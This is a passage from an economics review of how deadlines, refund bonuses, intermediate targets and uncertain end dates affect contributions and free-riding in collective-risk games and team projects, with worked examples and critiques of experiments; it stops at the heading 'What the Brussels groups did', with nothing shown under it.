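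The change came partly from the students' own impatience and partly from what they expected of others. When the benefits came late, students predicted that their partners would give less, and they were less willing to match what their partners gave. In a second study, Kölle and Lauer had to raise the return on each contribution by 92% to offset a year's delay in the benefits. They estimated the implied discount rate at about 50% a year, compared with around 30% in choices that affect only oneself. The published version, *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context* (2024), also reports that people cooperate less when the benefits come later.

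At that rate, €20 due in a year feels like about €10 due today, so a member can roughly halve the felt cost of a fair share by waiting a year. Researchers couldn't observe this reason to delay in a game lasting an hour. The evidence is indirect, however, because the students played a game without a target and didn't choose when to pay.

An experiment with a target, by Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and others, had a similar result. Kölle and Lauer report that cooperation in it fell by 23% when the reward came seven weeks later instead of the next day. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, the researchers based the experiment on Schelling's 1995 point that the generation paying for climate protection is not the one that will gain from it. In Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet notes that the players were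 anonymous and could not punish or reward one another, and that groups able to do so might have cooperated more.

### Paying people to pledge early

Crowdfunding can remove the financial risk of going first. In an assurance contract, the organiser collects the pledges only if they reach the target, much as in the subscription game that Admati and Perry found to be efficient. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested such contracts with groups of ten students. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student. Students could pledge as often as they liked for two minutes, and they saw each pledge as soon as it was made.

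Fewer than half of the projects reached their target, although every project was worth more than it cost and nobody could lose money on a failed one. The experimenters then added a refund bonus, which paid contributors to a failed project 20% of their pledge on top of their money back. In one version the bonus covered pledges made at any time, and in another only those made in the first minute. The bonus gives members a reason to pledge even if they expect the project to fail, so a project with no pledges is no longer a stable outcome.

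| Refund bonus | Projects funded | Average raised after one minute | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 164 | 0 |
| On pledges at any time | 60.5% | 165 | 21.4 |
| On pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 234 | 12.8 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The early bonus also led students to pledge sooner, and they kept pledging after it expired. In projects without a bonus, students who saw little early giving were significantly less likely to contribute in the second minute. Cason and colleagues show that early pledges should not affect the chance of success if members consider only the payoffs, since every pledge is refundable. They conclude that members take a slow start as a sign of free-riding and hold back in response.

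That is good evidence that delay can do harm even when late money counts as much as early money. The evidence that bringing pledges forward raises success is weaker. With the early bonus, about 70 dollars more had been raised by halfway than with the bonus available throughout, but the difference in success was not statistically significant. With an early bonus of 10%, only 49% of projects were funded. Most of the improvement may come from rewarding people for pledging at all. The clearer advantage of the early bonus is that it cost the organiser less.

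Each project also ran alongside another with different bonus terms, so a bonus on one could have drawn money away from the other. The other project's terms generally made no statistically significant difference, but the experiment had no sessions in which both projects lacked a bonus.

The students played many times, so the experiment bears on the prediction that experienced players wait more. As predicted, they left more of their pledges to the final seconds over repeated projects, and the success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each repetition. Cason and colleagues attribute the decline to poor coordination at the end. When everybody pledges in the last few seconds, nobody has time to respond to anybody else, and the game becomes much like one with a single round. In the 2008 game, by contrast, members always saw the total before they made their last contribution.

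### A trial in which waiting makes contributions cheaper

None of these experiments varied the cost of early action within the collective-risk game. Liang (2026) registered a trial that would do so, *When delaying action becomes attractive*. It would recruit 480 people online and put them in 120 groups of four. Each person would start with £10 and could buy up to two tokens in each of ten rounds. If a group collects 40 tokens, its members keep their remaining money. If it doesn't, each member has a 70% chance of losing that money.

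In half of the groups, a token always costs £0.50. In the other half, the price starts at £0.85 and falls by £0.05 a round, to £0.40 in round 10, so the cost of a fair share of ten tokens depends on when a member buys them.

| When a member buys ten tokens | Constant price | Falling price |
|---|---|---|
| Two a round in rounds 1 to 5 | £5.00 | £7.50 |
| One a round throughout | £5.00 | £6.25 |
| Two a round in rounds 6 to 10 | £5.00 | £5.00 |

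The cheapest plan under the falling price is the late pattern from the 2012 simulations, and it again leaves no slack, since four people buying two tokens in each of five rounds collect exactly 40. Early giving becomes very unattractive, because a member who buys a full fair share in the first five rounds ends up with £2.50 even if the group succeeds, while a member who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep £3.

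The main outcome is the share of groups that reach the target, and the second is the share of tokens that members buy in rounds 6 to 10. If groups facing a falling price buy later but succeed as often as the others, this would support the view that delay is harmless when late contributions still count in full. A lower success rate would be harder to interpret. The design equalises the lowest possible cost of reaching the target, but any group that starts before round 6 pays more under the falling price. Such a group might fail because some members waited, or because those who didn't wait ran short of money or gave up.

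The trial can reliably detect only a large effect. If 62% of the constant-price groups succeed, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points. The trial was still in development and had no results when the registry published the plan in July 2026. Its listed end date is 20 June 2027.

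## The case that a deadline reduces free-riding

Economists who study joint projects tend to see deadlines more favourably, because a deadline removes the option of leaving work to others and stepping in later if they don't do it. Without a deadline, every team member has that option, so everyone does too little and the project drags on.

### One period or two

Suppose Anna and Ben need a single breakthrough, worth €80 to each. Every period, each can make one attempt, which costs €10 and succeeds half the time. They can't see each other's attempts, but both know when a breakthrough has happened.

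If they have only one period, both try. When Ben tries, Anna's attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which is worth €20 to her. When he doesn't, her attempt is worth €40. Both amounts exceed the cost of trying, and Ben faces the same choice, so each can expect to earn €50.

If Anna and Ben have a second period in case the first fails, that second chance is worth €50 to each of them. An early breakthrough then raises Anna's earnings by only €30, from €50 to €80. If Ben tries in the first period, her attempt is worth a quarter of that €30, or €7.50, and she does better to wait. If Ben waits, her attempt is worth €15 and she should make it. One of them therefore tries while the other waits. Removing the second period raises the number of first-period attempts from one to two.

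The deadline increases early effort but leaves both players poorer. With two periods, the player who goes first can expect €55 and the one who waits €65, and the project succeeds 87.5% of the time instead of 75%.

The effect on effort also depends on the cost of an attempt and the number of breakthroughs the project needs. If an attempt cost less than about €6.70, Anna and Ben would both try in the first period whether or not there was a second. If the project needed three breakthroughs instead of one, the result would reverse. With two periods, each could expect €7.50 if both tried from the start and carried on while success was possible. A member who sat out the first period could expect only €5. With one period, they could make only two attempts, too few for three breakthroughs, so neither would try.

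### A project that may be impossible

In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study a team that doesn't know whether its project can succeed. According to Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, their model assumes that members can't observe each other's effort, that the cost of effort is proportional to its amount, and that breakthroughs arrive by chance if the project can succeed.

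Suppose Anna and Ben think there is a 50% chance that their project is feasible. If it is, each €10 attempt still succeeds half the time. Every failure makes them less confident that the project is feasible, so the next attempt is worth less.

| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the project is feasible | Value of the next attempt to one member | Value to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | €20.00 | €40.00 |
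| 1 | 33% | €13.30 | €26.70 |
| 2 | 20% | €8.00 | €16.00 |
| 3 | 11% | €4.40 | €8.90 |

After two failures, neither member would pay €10 for a third attempt worth €8 to them, although the pair would gain from it. This is ordinary free-riding, in which each member ignores the benefit to the other.

Uncertainty adds a reason to procrastinate. If Anna waits while Ben tries, he may succeed, and she then collects €80 at no cost. If he fails, she learns that her own attempt is less likely to succeed and may save the cost of making it. Ben can reason the same way. Bonatti and Hörner find that effort dwindles over time but doesn't stop until the project succeeds, and that larger teams take longer to succeed. Members probably keep working because waiting benefits them only while others are still working. If the others gave up for good, a member who still thought the project worth the cost would start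 again.

At a deadline, Anna has nothing to gain by waiting, so she compares only the benefit of an attempt with its cost. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, explain why a deadline can make a team better off here, even though it made Anna and Ben worse off in the first example. Without one, members work so little that they learn too slowly whether the project is feasible. A deadline speeds up the work and therefore the learning.

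Georgiadis (2017), in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, goes further and says the right deadline in this model produces the best possible outcome. That seems too strong. In the table, a deadline can't get anyone to make the third attempt, because even at the last moment that attempt is worth only €8 to the person who pays for it.

Closer monitoring may not help and can do harm. Suppose Anna and Ben agree to try once each, but Anna skips her attempt and Ben's fails. If Ben can't tell that she skipped, he believes that two attempts have failed, puts the chance that the project is feasible at 20%, and stops. If he can tell, he knows that only one attempt has failed, so he puts the chance at 33% and another attempt is worth his money. Anna's shirking then leads Ben to do extra work. Georgiadis reports that visible effort weakens incentives in Bonatti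 and Hörner's model but strengthens them in their 2017 model, where members learn from bad news instead of breakthroughs.

Deadlines may also be unnecessary if a team can write good contracts. In *Procrastination in Teams, Contract Design and Discrimination* (2011), Weinschenk finds that members who share the reward equally start work only shortly before the time limit, and that the best contract treats them unequally. In *Procrastination in teams and contract design* (2016), he concludes that deadlines don't benefit a team whose members can adjust their effort often and design their contracts optimally. The case for a deadline is therefore strongest for teams without such contracts.

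### When members can hide a success

Campbell and colleagues assume the partners know the project is feasible and ask what happens if a partner can conceal a breakthrough. In their model, neither of the two partners can see how hard the other works, and each further breakthrough adds less to the project's value. A partner who has made one breakthrough has no reason to work for a second. Delay costs both partners money, and either can end it at any time by carrying out the project.

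If both partners can see every breakthrough, they carry out the project after the first one. Far from the deadline, each works at the low rate δ/*c*, where δ is the cost of delay per month and *c* is the monthly cost of a unit of effort. At that rate, a partner saves as much by leaving work to the other as they lose through delay. The rate doesn't depend on the project's value, so even a very valuable project gets little effort until the deadline is near, when both work as hard as they can. But as with Anna and Ben, the deadline can't make them better off, and a short one makes them worse off.

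Close to the deadline, a partner who can hide a breakthrough will do so, because the other would stop working on hearing of it. This secrecy makes working more attractive, since a partner who succeeds may also benefit from what the other later achieves. The drawback is that both may have finished and be waiting for the deadline, each unaware that the other has finished too.

An example shows how much the date of the deadline can matter. Suppose a partner working at full effort has a breakthrough about once a month on average. The first breakthrough is worth €10,000 to each partner and a second is worth €2,000. Full effort costs €4,000 a month, and delay costs each partner €200 a month. Campbell and colleagues' formulas then give these expected earnings per partner.

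| Deadline | Both see a breakthrough | Only the successful partner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| 1.4 months | €6,000 | €7,200 |
| 4 months | €6,000 | €6,700 |
| 7.5 months or more | €6,000 | €6,000 |

When success is hidden, the best deadline is about 1.4 months. A shorter one cuts off useful work. With deadlines between 1.4 and 7.5 months, the partners do the same total amount of work and lose €200 for each month they wait. With longer deadlines, they start by working slowly and announcing any success at once, and extra time no longer changes their expected earnings. The best deadline is shorter if effort is more expensive and longer if breakthroughs are more valuable.

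### Working towards a known total

The model in Georgiadis is closer to a collective-risk dilemma, because members know the total they need and steady work is sure to reach it. Each member receives a fixed reward when the group completes the project, provided it does so by the deadline. Members prefer to receive money sooner, and each extra unit of effort at any moment is more burdensome than the last, so cramming is harder on them than spreading out the same work.

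If group members can see progress continuously and have no deadline, they work too little and finish too late. A shorter deadline raises effort throughout the project. But if the deadline is too short, the effort required outweighs the reward and the members abandon the project.

Suppose two members would each receive €100,000 on completion and discount future money at 10% a year, and that the best time for them to finish is after about five years. The model then gives these results.

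| Deadline | When they finish | Value to each member at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 years | €29,000 |
| 5.1 years | 5.1 years | €35,900 |
| 2 years | 2 years | €9,600 |
| 1.5 years | Never | €0 |

A well-chosen deadline raises the project's value to its contributors by almost a quarter, but a two-year deadline would leave them much worse off than no deadline.

Even under the best deadline, members do too much work early, each hoping that visible progress will encourage the others to work harder later. Georgiadis shows that they stop doing this if nobody can check progress before the deadline, and that the right deadline can then produce the best possible outcome. In the example, though, hiding progress would add only about €60 to each member's €35,900, so almost all of the gain comes from the deadline itself. Hiding progress can also backfire, because if no member would finish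 the project alone, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody works.

A burst of work near the deadline need not be a sign of free-riding. Külpmann studies teams that know the deadline but not how much work they need to do. Their effort always rises just before the deadline, even under the plan that is best for the whole team. Free-riding instead affects the total amount of work, which at every moment is no higher than under that plan.

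### A deadline that members can extend

In all these models, a deadline works by making members believe they will get no further chance. That belief is hard to sustain if the members set the date themselves. Once Anna and Ben have failed in a single period, ending their first project gives them nothing more, while another period is worth €50 to each, so both would want to extend. If they foresee this, they will act from the start as if they had two periods, and one of them will wait.

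A deadline can get both members to try even if they think it might be extended. Let *e* be the chance of an extension after a failure. If Ben tries in the first period, Anna's own attempt is worth a quarter of (€80 − €50*e*), which covers the €10 cost if *e* is at most 80%. More expensive attempts require a firmer deadline. If an attempt cost €15, both would try only if the chance of an extension were below about 44%.

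Georgiadis proposes a way around the problem. Members can complete the project only on a date when they check progress, so they schedule one check for the best completion date and the next for much later. Anyone who shirks before the first check then risks delaying everyone's reward until the second. The first check acts as a deadline that members have their own reasons to meet. But this works only if members believe they will keep to the schedule, and if the project is almost finished at the first check, they will be tempted to add another a week later.

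Members can't postpone a deadline set by the danger itself, such as the arrival of a flood, but they can vote to postpone a date they chose for being ready. That date will constrain them only if extending it carries a penalty or needs the consent of someone who would refuse.

### What carries over to collective-risk dilemmas

Avoiding a catastrophe gives members an incentive similar to that in a joint project, where a team that fails only misses its reward. In the 2008 game at 90% risk, a member with €20 left keeps all of it if the group succeeds and an average of €2 if it fails, so success is worth €18. As in the project models, a member whose last contribution will decide the outcome can't leave it to someone else.

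The timing of payment matters more. Teams in these models gain by finishing early, but the groups in the 2008 game gained nothing by reaching €120 before round 10. A shorter deadline therefore loses most of its benefit, while the weak incentive to start early remains. If delay does not reduce the value of the payment, δ is zero, and the formula for partners who can see each other's breakthroughs predicts no effort until the deadline is near, similar to the late giving in simulated collective-risk games.

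Setting the deadline too early is still a risk, because it can bring contributions forward without making success more likely. If the 2008 game were cut from ten rounds to five, a group could succeed only if every member gave the maximum in every round. With four rounds, the target would be out of reach, so nobody would have a financial reason to give anything. A shorter game would also leave members fewer chances to respond to one another.

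Hidden effort is the other large difference. In the 2008 game, members saw every contribution, and conditional cooperators rely on that information. Nobody could reach the target alone, so hiding progress could leave a group stuck at zero, the bad equilibrium that Georgiadis also finds. His argument for infrequent progress checks applies to a team that already expects to finish, but not to a group that still has to build that confidence. Bonatti and Hörner's argument that deadlines speed up learning doesn't apply to the 2008 game either, because its members already knew they could reach the target.

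### Experiments on waiting for others

People may also put off work for reasons these models leave out. In *Do Teams Procrastinate?*, Goerg, Kube and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in which teams of two worked on a project. When both members could choose their effort, some worked in a pattern that looked like strategic procrastination. The experimenters then let only one member choose and fixed the other's effort, either throughout the project or only shortly before the deadline. The results suggested that concern for the other person, rather than strategy, had caused the pattern. If so, a deadline that removes the strategic reason to wait might change behavior less than the models predict.

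Talking offers another way to reduce delay. *Can Communication Mitigate Strategic Delays in Investment Timing?* (Mermer, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2023) tested this with 160 participants in Amsterdam, in groups of two and four. Each member chose a time from 0 to 100 (never) to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good project paid everyone 100 points minus the time of the earliest investment. Only the earliest investor paid the cost, which was a quarter of that amount, and members who tied for first shared it.

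Half of the participants could join a chat before choosing. The others had no chat.

| | Average delay without chat | Average delay with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, first period | 29.9 | 14.1 |
| Groups of four, first period | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| Pairs, all periods | 42.4 | 24.9 |
| Groups of four, all periods | 21.6 | 17.1 |

Chat significantly reduced delay in pairs, both in the first period and over all periods. In groups of four, the reduction was significant only in the first period.

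The chat was voluntary, and all four members joined it in only a quarter of cases. When all four joined and agreed on a time, the average delay was 1.3. When only three joined and agreed, the fourth could let them pay, and earned 65.6 points on average compared with their 58.5. Some of those who had joined refused to pay for someone who hadn't, and chose very late times instead. Mermer and colleagues also attribute the weaker effect in groups of four to the many chats that ended without agreement.

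The experiment doesn't test deadlines, because every group had the same time limit. Each group also needed only one investor. This may explain why groups of four invested earlier than pairs even without chat, since they were more likely to include someone willing to go first. In a collective-risk dilemma, one willing member is not enough. But a member who stays out of the talks also has less power to exploit the others if they can't reach the target without that member. And a group that faces a danger only once is more like the groups in the experiment's first period, when talking helped both pairs and groups of four, than those in later periods, when participants had learned what they could gain by staying silent.

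## Do intermediate targets raise final success or only move effort?

An intermediate target adds an earlier deadline, but members can put off contributing until it approaches, just as they can with the final one. Suppose the 2008 game required €60 by the end of round 5. A group can raise €24 a round, so its members could give nothing in rounds 1 and 2, catch up in rounds 3 to 5, and then start waiting again. Contributions would come in two bursts instead of one. Groups would succeed more often only if meeting the first target changed what members did afterwards.

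Three experiments offer evidence on whether intermediate targets raise final success or only move effort. In all three, missing a stage could cost members money, so the results show the combined effect of a target and a penalty, not the effect of a target alone.

### One target at the halfway point

Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011), in *Cooperative interaction of rich and poor can be catalyzed*, had 57 groups of six play a ten-round game with a target of €120. Each member had operating funds to contribute from and a separate endowment that they couldn't spend. Rich members had €40 in operating funds and €60 in endowment, and poor members had half as much of each. Some groups were all rich, some all poor, and some had three members of each kind. If a group missed €120, its members kept their unspent operating funds but had a 90% risk of losing the endowment.

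About half of the groups also had to collect €60 by the end of round 5. If they didn't, each of the remaining five rounds carried a 20% chance of a "climate event" that took 10% of every member's operating funds and endowment. A group that missed the target would therefore face one such event on average.

In these groups, giving peaked in round 5 and then dropped. It recovered in the rich and mixed groups but stayed low in the poor ones.

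| Groups | Reached €120 with no intermediate target | Reached €120 with an intermediate target |
|---|---|---|
| All rich | All | All |
| Mixed | About 60% | Two thirds |
| All poor | None of 8 | 3 of 9 |

There is good evidence that intermediate targets increase early giving. Poor and mixed groups were significantly more likely to have contributed €60 by round 5 when the rules required it. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* (2011) reports that six of the nine poor groups and all the mixed groups reached this target, while the paper itself gives 60% of the poor groups and almost all the mixed ones.

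The effect on final success is much less certain. The rich groups had no room to improve. Among the poor groups, all three successes came with the intermediate target, but chance alone would produce that split about one time in eight. In the mixed groups, the reported rates amount to seven successes out of twelve without the target and eight out of twelve with it. However, the paper lists four failed mixed groups without the target and five with it, the reverse of what these rates imply. The paper probably swapped the two counts, but a difference of one group would mean little in either direction.

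Among mixed groups that failed, those with an intermediate target came closer to the final target, collecting €113 on average instead of €97. The Max Planck Society says a near miss could be good enough for the real climate. In the game, however, these groups paid more and still faced the same 90% risk.

### Why poor groups might gain from an early target

Six poor members had exactly €120 to spend between them, so all of them had to give every euro to reach the target. They also risked more by contributing than players in the 2008 game did, because unspent operating funds were safe in the 2011 game and a member who gave €20 to a group that failed lost the full €20. In 2008, members of a failed group would probably lose their savings anyway, so a wasted contribution cost them little.

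That made confidence in the others important. Suppose a poor member must choose between giving €20 and giving nothing, and the group will fail without the money. A member who gives the €20 ends up with €30 if the group succeeds and can expect €3 if it fails. A member who gives nothing can expect €23. Giving is therefore better only if the chance that the others will do their part is at least 74%. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for other players and shows how they change once a member has paid half of a fair share.

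| Member | Confidence needed before paying anything | Confidence needed to pay the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, 2011 game | 74% | 37% |
| Rich, 2011 game | 37% | 19% |
| 2008 game at 90% risk | 11% | 6% |

If a poor group has collected €60 by round 5, its members need only half as much confidence to keep paying, and having seen one another pay gives them more reason for confidence. If the group misses this halfway target, a single climate event before everyone has finished paying leaves it with less than €120 in total. At least two poor groups still failed after meeting the halfway target, which left their members worse off than if they had never started.

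In the mixed groups, the intermediate target changed who paid. The less the three poor members gave in the first five rounds, the more the three rich members gave, a pattern that didn't appear without the target. Rich members also gave more in mixed groups than in all-rich ones. They had the most to lose from an event, and with a target due in round 5, they had to decide early whether to cover the shortfall.

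All the rich groups and more than half of the mixed ones succeeded without a near-term link between climate risks and planning. Milinski and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such a link is necessary, though not sufficient, for successful negotiations.

### A milestone that can end the game

The penalty in the 2011 game was mild for anyone with money to spare. Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2014) tested a much harsher one in *Is regulation by milestones efficiency enhancing?* If the group missed the final target, every player could lose everything, and missing an intermediate target could bring the same total loss earlier. They varied the size of the milestones, the return on contributions and the risk. According to the 2010 version of the paper, they started from a linear public goods game, in which the group's benefit is proportional to the amount contributed.

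The milestones had some observed effects, but did not by themselves guarantee that groups reached their targets. A guarantee is a demanding standard, and milestones could moderately improve success without meeting it.

Adding a milestone of this kind to the 2008 game shows why its effect could go either way. Suppose a group that hasn't collected €60 by the end of round 5 immediately faces a risk *p* of losing everything, and faces the same risk again if it misses €120 at the end. A member of a group that pays on time keeps €20. A member whose refusal to pay makes the group miss both targets keeps €40(1 − *p*)² on average, and one who pays €10 and then stops, so that the group misses only the second target, keeps €30(1 − *p*) on average. If the others won't cover the gap, paying a fair share is the best choice when the risk is at least one third, compared with at least one half under a single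 deadline.

The milestone thus strengthens the incentive to contribute, but it also makes a slow start riskier. At 90% risk, six members who planned to contribute the maximum from round 6 would have reached the target in the ordinary game. With the milestone, they have a 10% chance of keeping their money past round 5. The harsher penalty also doesn't help a group in which nobody expects the others to contribute, because one member can contribute at most €20 by round 5.

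### Four targets in ten rounds

The largest of the three experiments used smaller and more frequent stages. For *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2025) recruited 540 students at the University of Nottingham in early 2023. Their 90 groups played the 2008 game at 90% risk, with pounds instead of euros. The screen didn't show the running total, but members had pen and paper to track it.

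Thirty groups had no intermediate targets. The other 60 had to reach £24, £48, £72 and £96 by the end of rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In half of these 60 groups, every member lost £1 each time the group missed a target. In the other half, every member lost £1 for missing the first target, £4 for the second, £8 for the third and £16 for the fourth. The losses came out of the same £40 that members contributed from.

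Meeting these targets did not make success more expensive, because the money also counted toward the £120. Yet only nine of the 30 groups with fixed losses and 12 of the 30 with rising losses met all four targets. Milinski and Innocenti list each group's losses, so readers can count how many groups missed each target under the rising schedule.

| Target | Loss per member | Groups that missed it |
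|---|---|---|
| £24 by round 2 | £1 | 13 of 30 |
| £48 by round 4 | £4 | 6 of 30 |
| £72 by round 6 | £8 | 7 of 30 |
| £96 by round 8 | £16 | 6 of 30 |

Among groups facing a fixed £1 loss, about 11 of 30 on average missed each target. So the larger losses may have persuaded some groups to pay on time. But the target with the smallest loss for missing it also came first, when members had seen only one round of one another's choices, and some groups may have needed longer to get organised.

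The penalties clearly changed when groups contributed. Without intermediate targets, groups gave less than the even pace of £12 a round until round 8. Groups facing fixed losses gave more than £12 in rounds 2 and 6, when targets were due, and groups facing rising losses did so in rounds 3, 4, 6 and 8. Contributions then fell back, as they had after round 5 in the 2011 experiment.

Final success was about the same in all three conditions. Most groups with intermediate targets reached £120, and at least nine of the 30 groups without them fell short. Members facing rising losses took home less money than the others.

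However, with 30 groups per condition, the experiment could detect only large differences. If 21 groups succeeded without intermediate targets and 27 succeeded with them, the success rate would rise from 70% to 90%, but the difference would still not be statistically significant. The result therefore rules out a dramatic effect of staging but leaves a moderate one possible.

### How penalties can use up the money

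Penalties can also cause the failure they are meant to prevent. Suppose five members of a group each give £2 a round and the sixth gives nothing. The group collects £20 every two rounds instead of £24, so it misses all four intermediate targets. After round 8 the account holds £80, and the five decide to make up the difference by each giving £4 in each of the last two rounds.

| | No intermediate targets | £1 losses | Rising losses |
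|---|---|---|---|
| Loss due from each member by round 8 | £0 | £4 | £29 |
| Left to each of the five after round 8 | £24 | £20 | £0 |
| Group can still reach £120 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each of the five keeps at the end | £16 | £12 | Nothing |

Under the rising schedule, each of the five has £11 left when the £16 loss arrives. The sixth member has £11 after paying all the losses and can give at most £8 of it, so nothing can save the group. If the five had covered the shortfall from the beginning, they would have given the same £24 each, met every target and kept £16 under any of the schedules. Late compensation, which works in the ordinary game, was certain to fail here because the losses rose.

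A group starts with £240 and needs £120, so it can lose at most £20 per member. Missing the last two targets costs £24 per member, which is more than the group can lose. Four groups in the experiment missed both, and all four failed. Milinski and Innocenti also describe groups that had raised about £95 by round 8 and could no longer reach the final target.

An equal loss also takes the largest share of remaining money from the members who have already given the most. After a £16 loss, a member who had paid £16 has £8 left, while one who had paid nothing has £24. Most of the remaining money therefore belongs to the members least willing to contribute it.

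These failures make the equal success rates harder to interpret. If rising losses caused some groups to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, the targets must have helped about as many others succeed. Or perhaps the failed groups would have failed under any timetable, which is closer to what Milinski and Innocenti believe.

### The argument about steady free-riders

Their explanation is that a group's success depends on its members, not its timetable. They divide players into "fair players", who gave at least £20 over the game, and "extortioners", who gave less. The term "extortioners" comes from Press and Dyson, who showed in 2012 that in repeated two-player games, one player can follow a strategy that secures an unfair share of the earnings, and the other does best by giving in.

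In the ordinary game at 90% risk, members likewise do best to cover for one or two others who give nothing, but not for three, because they would then have to give everything they have. Penalties for missed stages change little here because the free-riders ignore them, the others would have covered the shortfall anyway, and groups with too many free-riders fail with or without stages.

Several findings fit this account. About the same number of players in each condition gave less than a fair share: 65 of 180 without intermediate targets, 65 with fixed losses and 60 with rising ones. Each type of player's average contribution didn't differ significantly between conditions. Players' first choices predicted their total contributions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. Groups with more low contributors missed the final target more often. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders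 undermine climate protection* (2026) goes further and describes extortioners, about 40% of participants in this and other studies, as a fixed type who cannot be disciplined.

Milinski and Innocenti classified the players after the game by how much they had given, but a total below £20 can have several causes. Someone who gives £2 in each of nine rounds and then stops because the account already holds £120 has given only £18, and counts as an extortioner. So does a conditional cooperator who stopped contributing when others didn't pay. Under the rising schedule, a member who pays £24 in losses has only £16 to contribute, and also counts as an extortioner even if they were willing to give more.

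Part of the result also follows from how players are classified. A group misses £120 only if its members give less than £20 on average, so every failed group must contain at least one extortioner. In a group that collects exactly £120, the total that some members give above £20 must equal the total by which others fall short. This holds whether fair players were covering for stubborn free-riders or some members cut back because others were generous.

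The first-round choices are better evidence because players made them before seeing what anyone else did. They suggest that people differ from the start. But these correlations account for only 28% to 37% of the variation in how players ranked by total contribution, so much of the rest could come from how players responded to events.

Alt, Gallier and colleagues tested collective minimum contributions as part of a mechanism meant to raise giving step by step. Binding minimums improved the mechanism, but non-binding ones didn't. When others gave less than the minimum, even participants who had cooperated at first began to give less. Some of them might have ended up as extortioners under the Nottingham classification.

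In the groups with intermediate targets, between 42% and 46% of the fair players did not give in to extortion. They gave exactly £20 and so covered nobody's shortfall. One group with four extortioners succeeded only because its other two members gave £40 and £28. The member who gave £40 ended with nothing, and could have expected at least £4 by not contributing. Generosity explains that choice better than a calculated response to extortion does.

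The claim that free-riders cannot be disciplined is even harder to support, because every penalty in the experiment fell on the whole group, not on individuals. A stronger test would measure how cooperative people are in a separate game, put known numbers of free-riders into each group, and then vary the timetable.

### What could explain the different results

Members of the 2011 poor groups needed to be fairly sure of the others before paying, and a successful first half could provide that assurance. Nottingham students needed only 11% confidence in the others, so their main difficulty was deciding who would pay. In the mixed groups of 2011, the rich members were obvious candidates to give more, but the Nottingham students all had the same endowment, and nothing marked any of them out.

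The penalties also differed in size. In Nottingham, a £1 loss gave a free-rider little reason to contribute, since in the example with one free-rider, that member would have had to pay £4 to save £1 at each target. The later losses under the rising schedule were large enough to make such a payment worthwhile, but only if the others refused to cover the gap. By then, having missed two targets could leave the group unable to finish. The 2011 penalty took a percentage of what members still had, so it could hurt a rich or mixed group without using up its funds. A penalty helps only if it outweighs the gain from waiting and leaves the group enough money to reach the final target.

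Fair players with intermediate targets also seem to have paid extra to be safe. Among groups that overshot £120, the average excess was £4.60 without intermediate targets, £6.77 with fixed losses and £8.57 with rising losses. The excess didn't help the groups succeed, but it went toward planting trees.

A penalty on individuals who had fallen behind would target free-riders without also penalizing members who had contributed, but none of the three experiments tried it. If a member's later obligations depend on their own earlier contributions, they may hold back early to keep those obligations low. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) tested for this behavior. Milinski and Innocenti report that people did hold back, so requirements that keep rising can backfire. They contrast their own result with an experiment in which frequent voluntary commitments improved cooperation,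 which suggests it may also matter whether members choose the steps themselves.

Where the penalty money goes could matter as much as the size of the penalty. All three experiments modelled losses caused by nature, such as storm damage, in which the money is destroyed. Freytag and colleagues note that political agencies might also regulate by milestones. An agency could put its fines into the common account. In the example with one free-rider, fining each of the six members £1 at the first target would have raised £6, more than the £4 the group was short.

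## Does an uncertain deadline work better than a known one?

Another way to discourage waiting is to leave the final date unknown. But then the group can't plan how to pace its contributions, and it may run out of time while its members are still willing to pay.

*Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, by Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2020), tested this with 246 people in Brussels, most of them students. The endowment, cap, target and 90% risk were the same as in the 2008 game, with units instead of euros, but the instructions didn't mention the climate. Twelve groups played exactly ten rounds. For another 14 groups, the game had a one in three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. For the last 15, it had a one in five chance of ending after round 6 and after each later round. Every version averaged ten rounds.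 Participants had to show they understood the rules before starting.

### How much time a group really has

The uncertain games last ten rounds on average, but most end sooner, because a few very long games pull the average up. When the game can end from round 6 onward, 20% of games end in round 6, 49% have ended by round 8 and 67% by round 10. A group that gives 12 units a round doesn't reach 120 until round 10, so it falls short in the 59% of games that end earlier.

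| Average pace | Target reached in | Falls short if the end can come from round 8 | Falls short if the end can come from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units a round | Round 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 units a round | Round 8 | 0% | 36% |
| 13.3 units a round | Round 9 | 33% | 49% |
| 12 units a round | Round 10 | 56% | 59% |

The late plan that did best in simulations with a known deadline was to contribute nothing for five rounds and then the maximum. It also reaches 120 in round 10, so under an uncertain deadline it fails as often as the even pace does.

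Giving faster doesn't increase the total each member has to give. If the game can end as early as round 6 and all six members have given their 20 units by then, each is certain to keep 20. If they give 2 units a round instead, each can expect to keep only about 9.7. The earliest possible end therefore works like a deadline. Members can safely put off giving for only one round if the game may end after round 6, compared with five in the ordinary game.

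Hurrying has a drawback, though, because waiting also protected members from free-riders. Suppose five members give 4 units in each of the first five rounds and Ben gives nothing. The account holds 100. If the five each give 4 more in round 6, they reach the target and keep 16 units each. If they wait for Ben to pay his 20 units, he needs until round 10, and the game will probably end first. Even if he starts paying at once, each of the five would keep only about 9.4 units on average. They do better to pay his share, and he keeps all 40 of his units.

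### What the Brussels groups did

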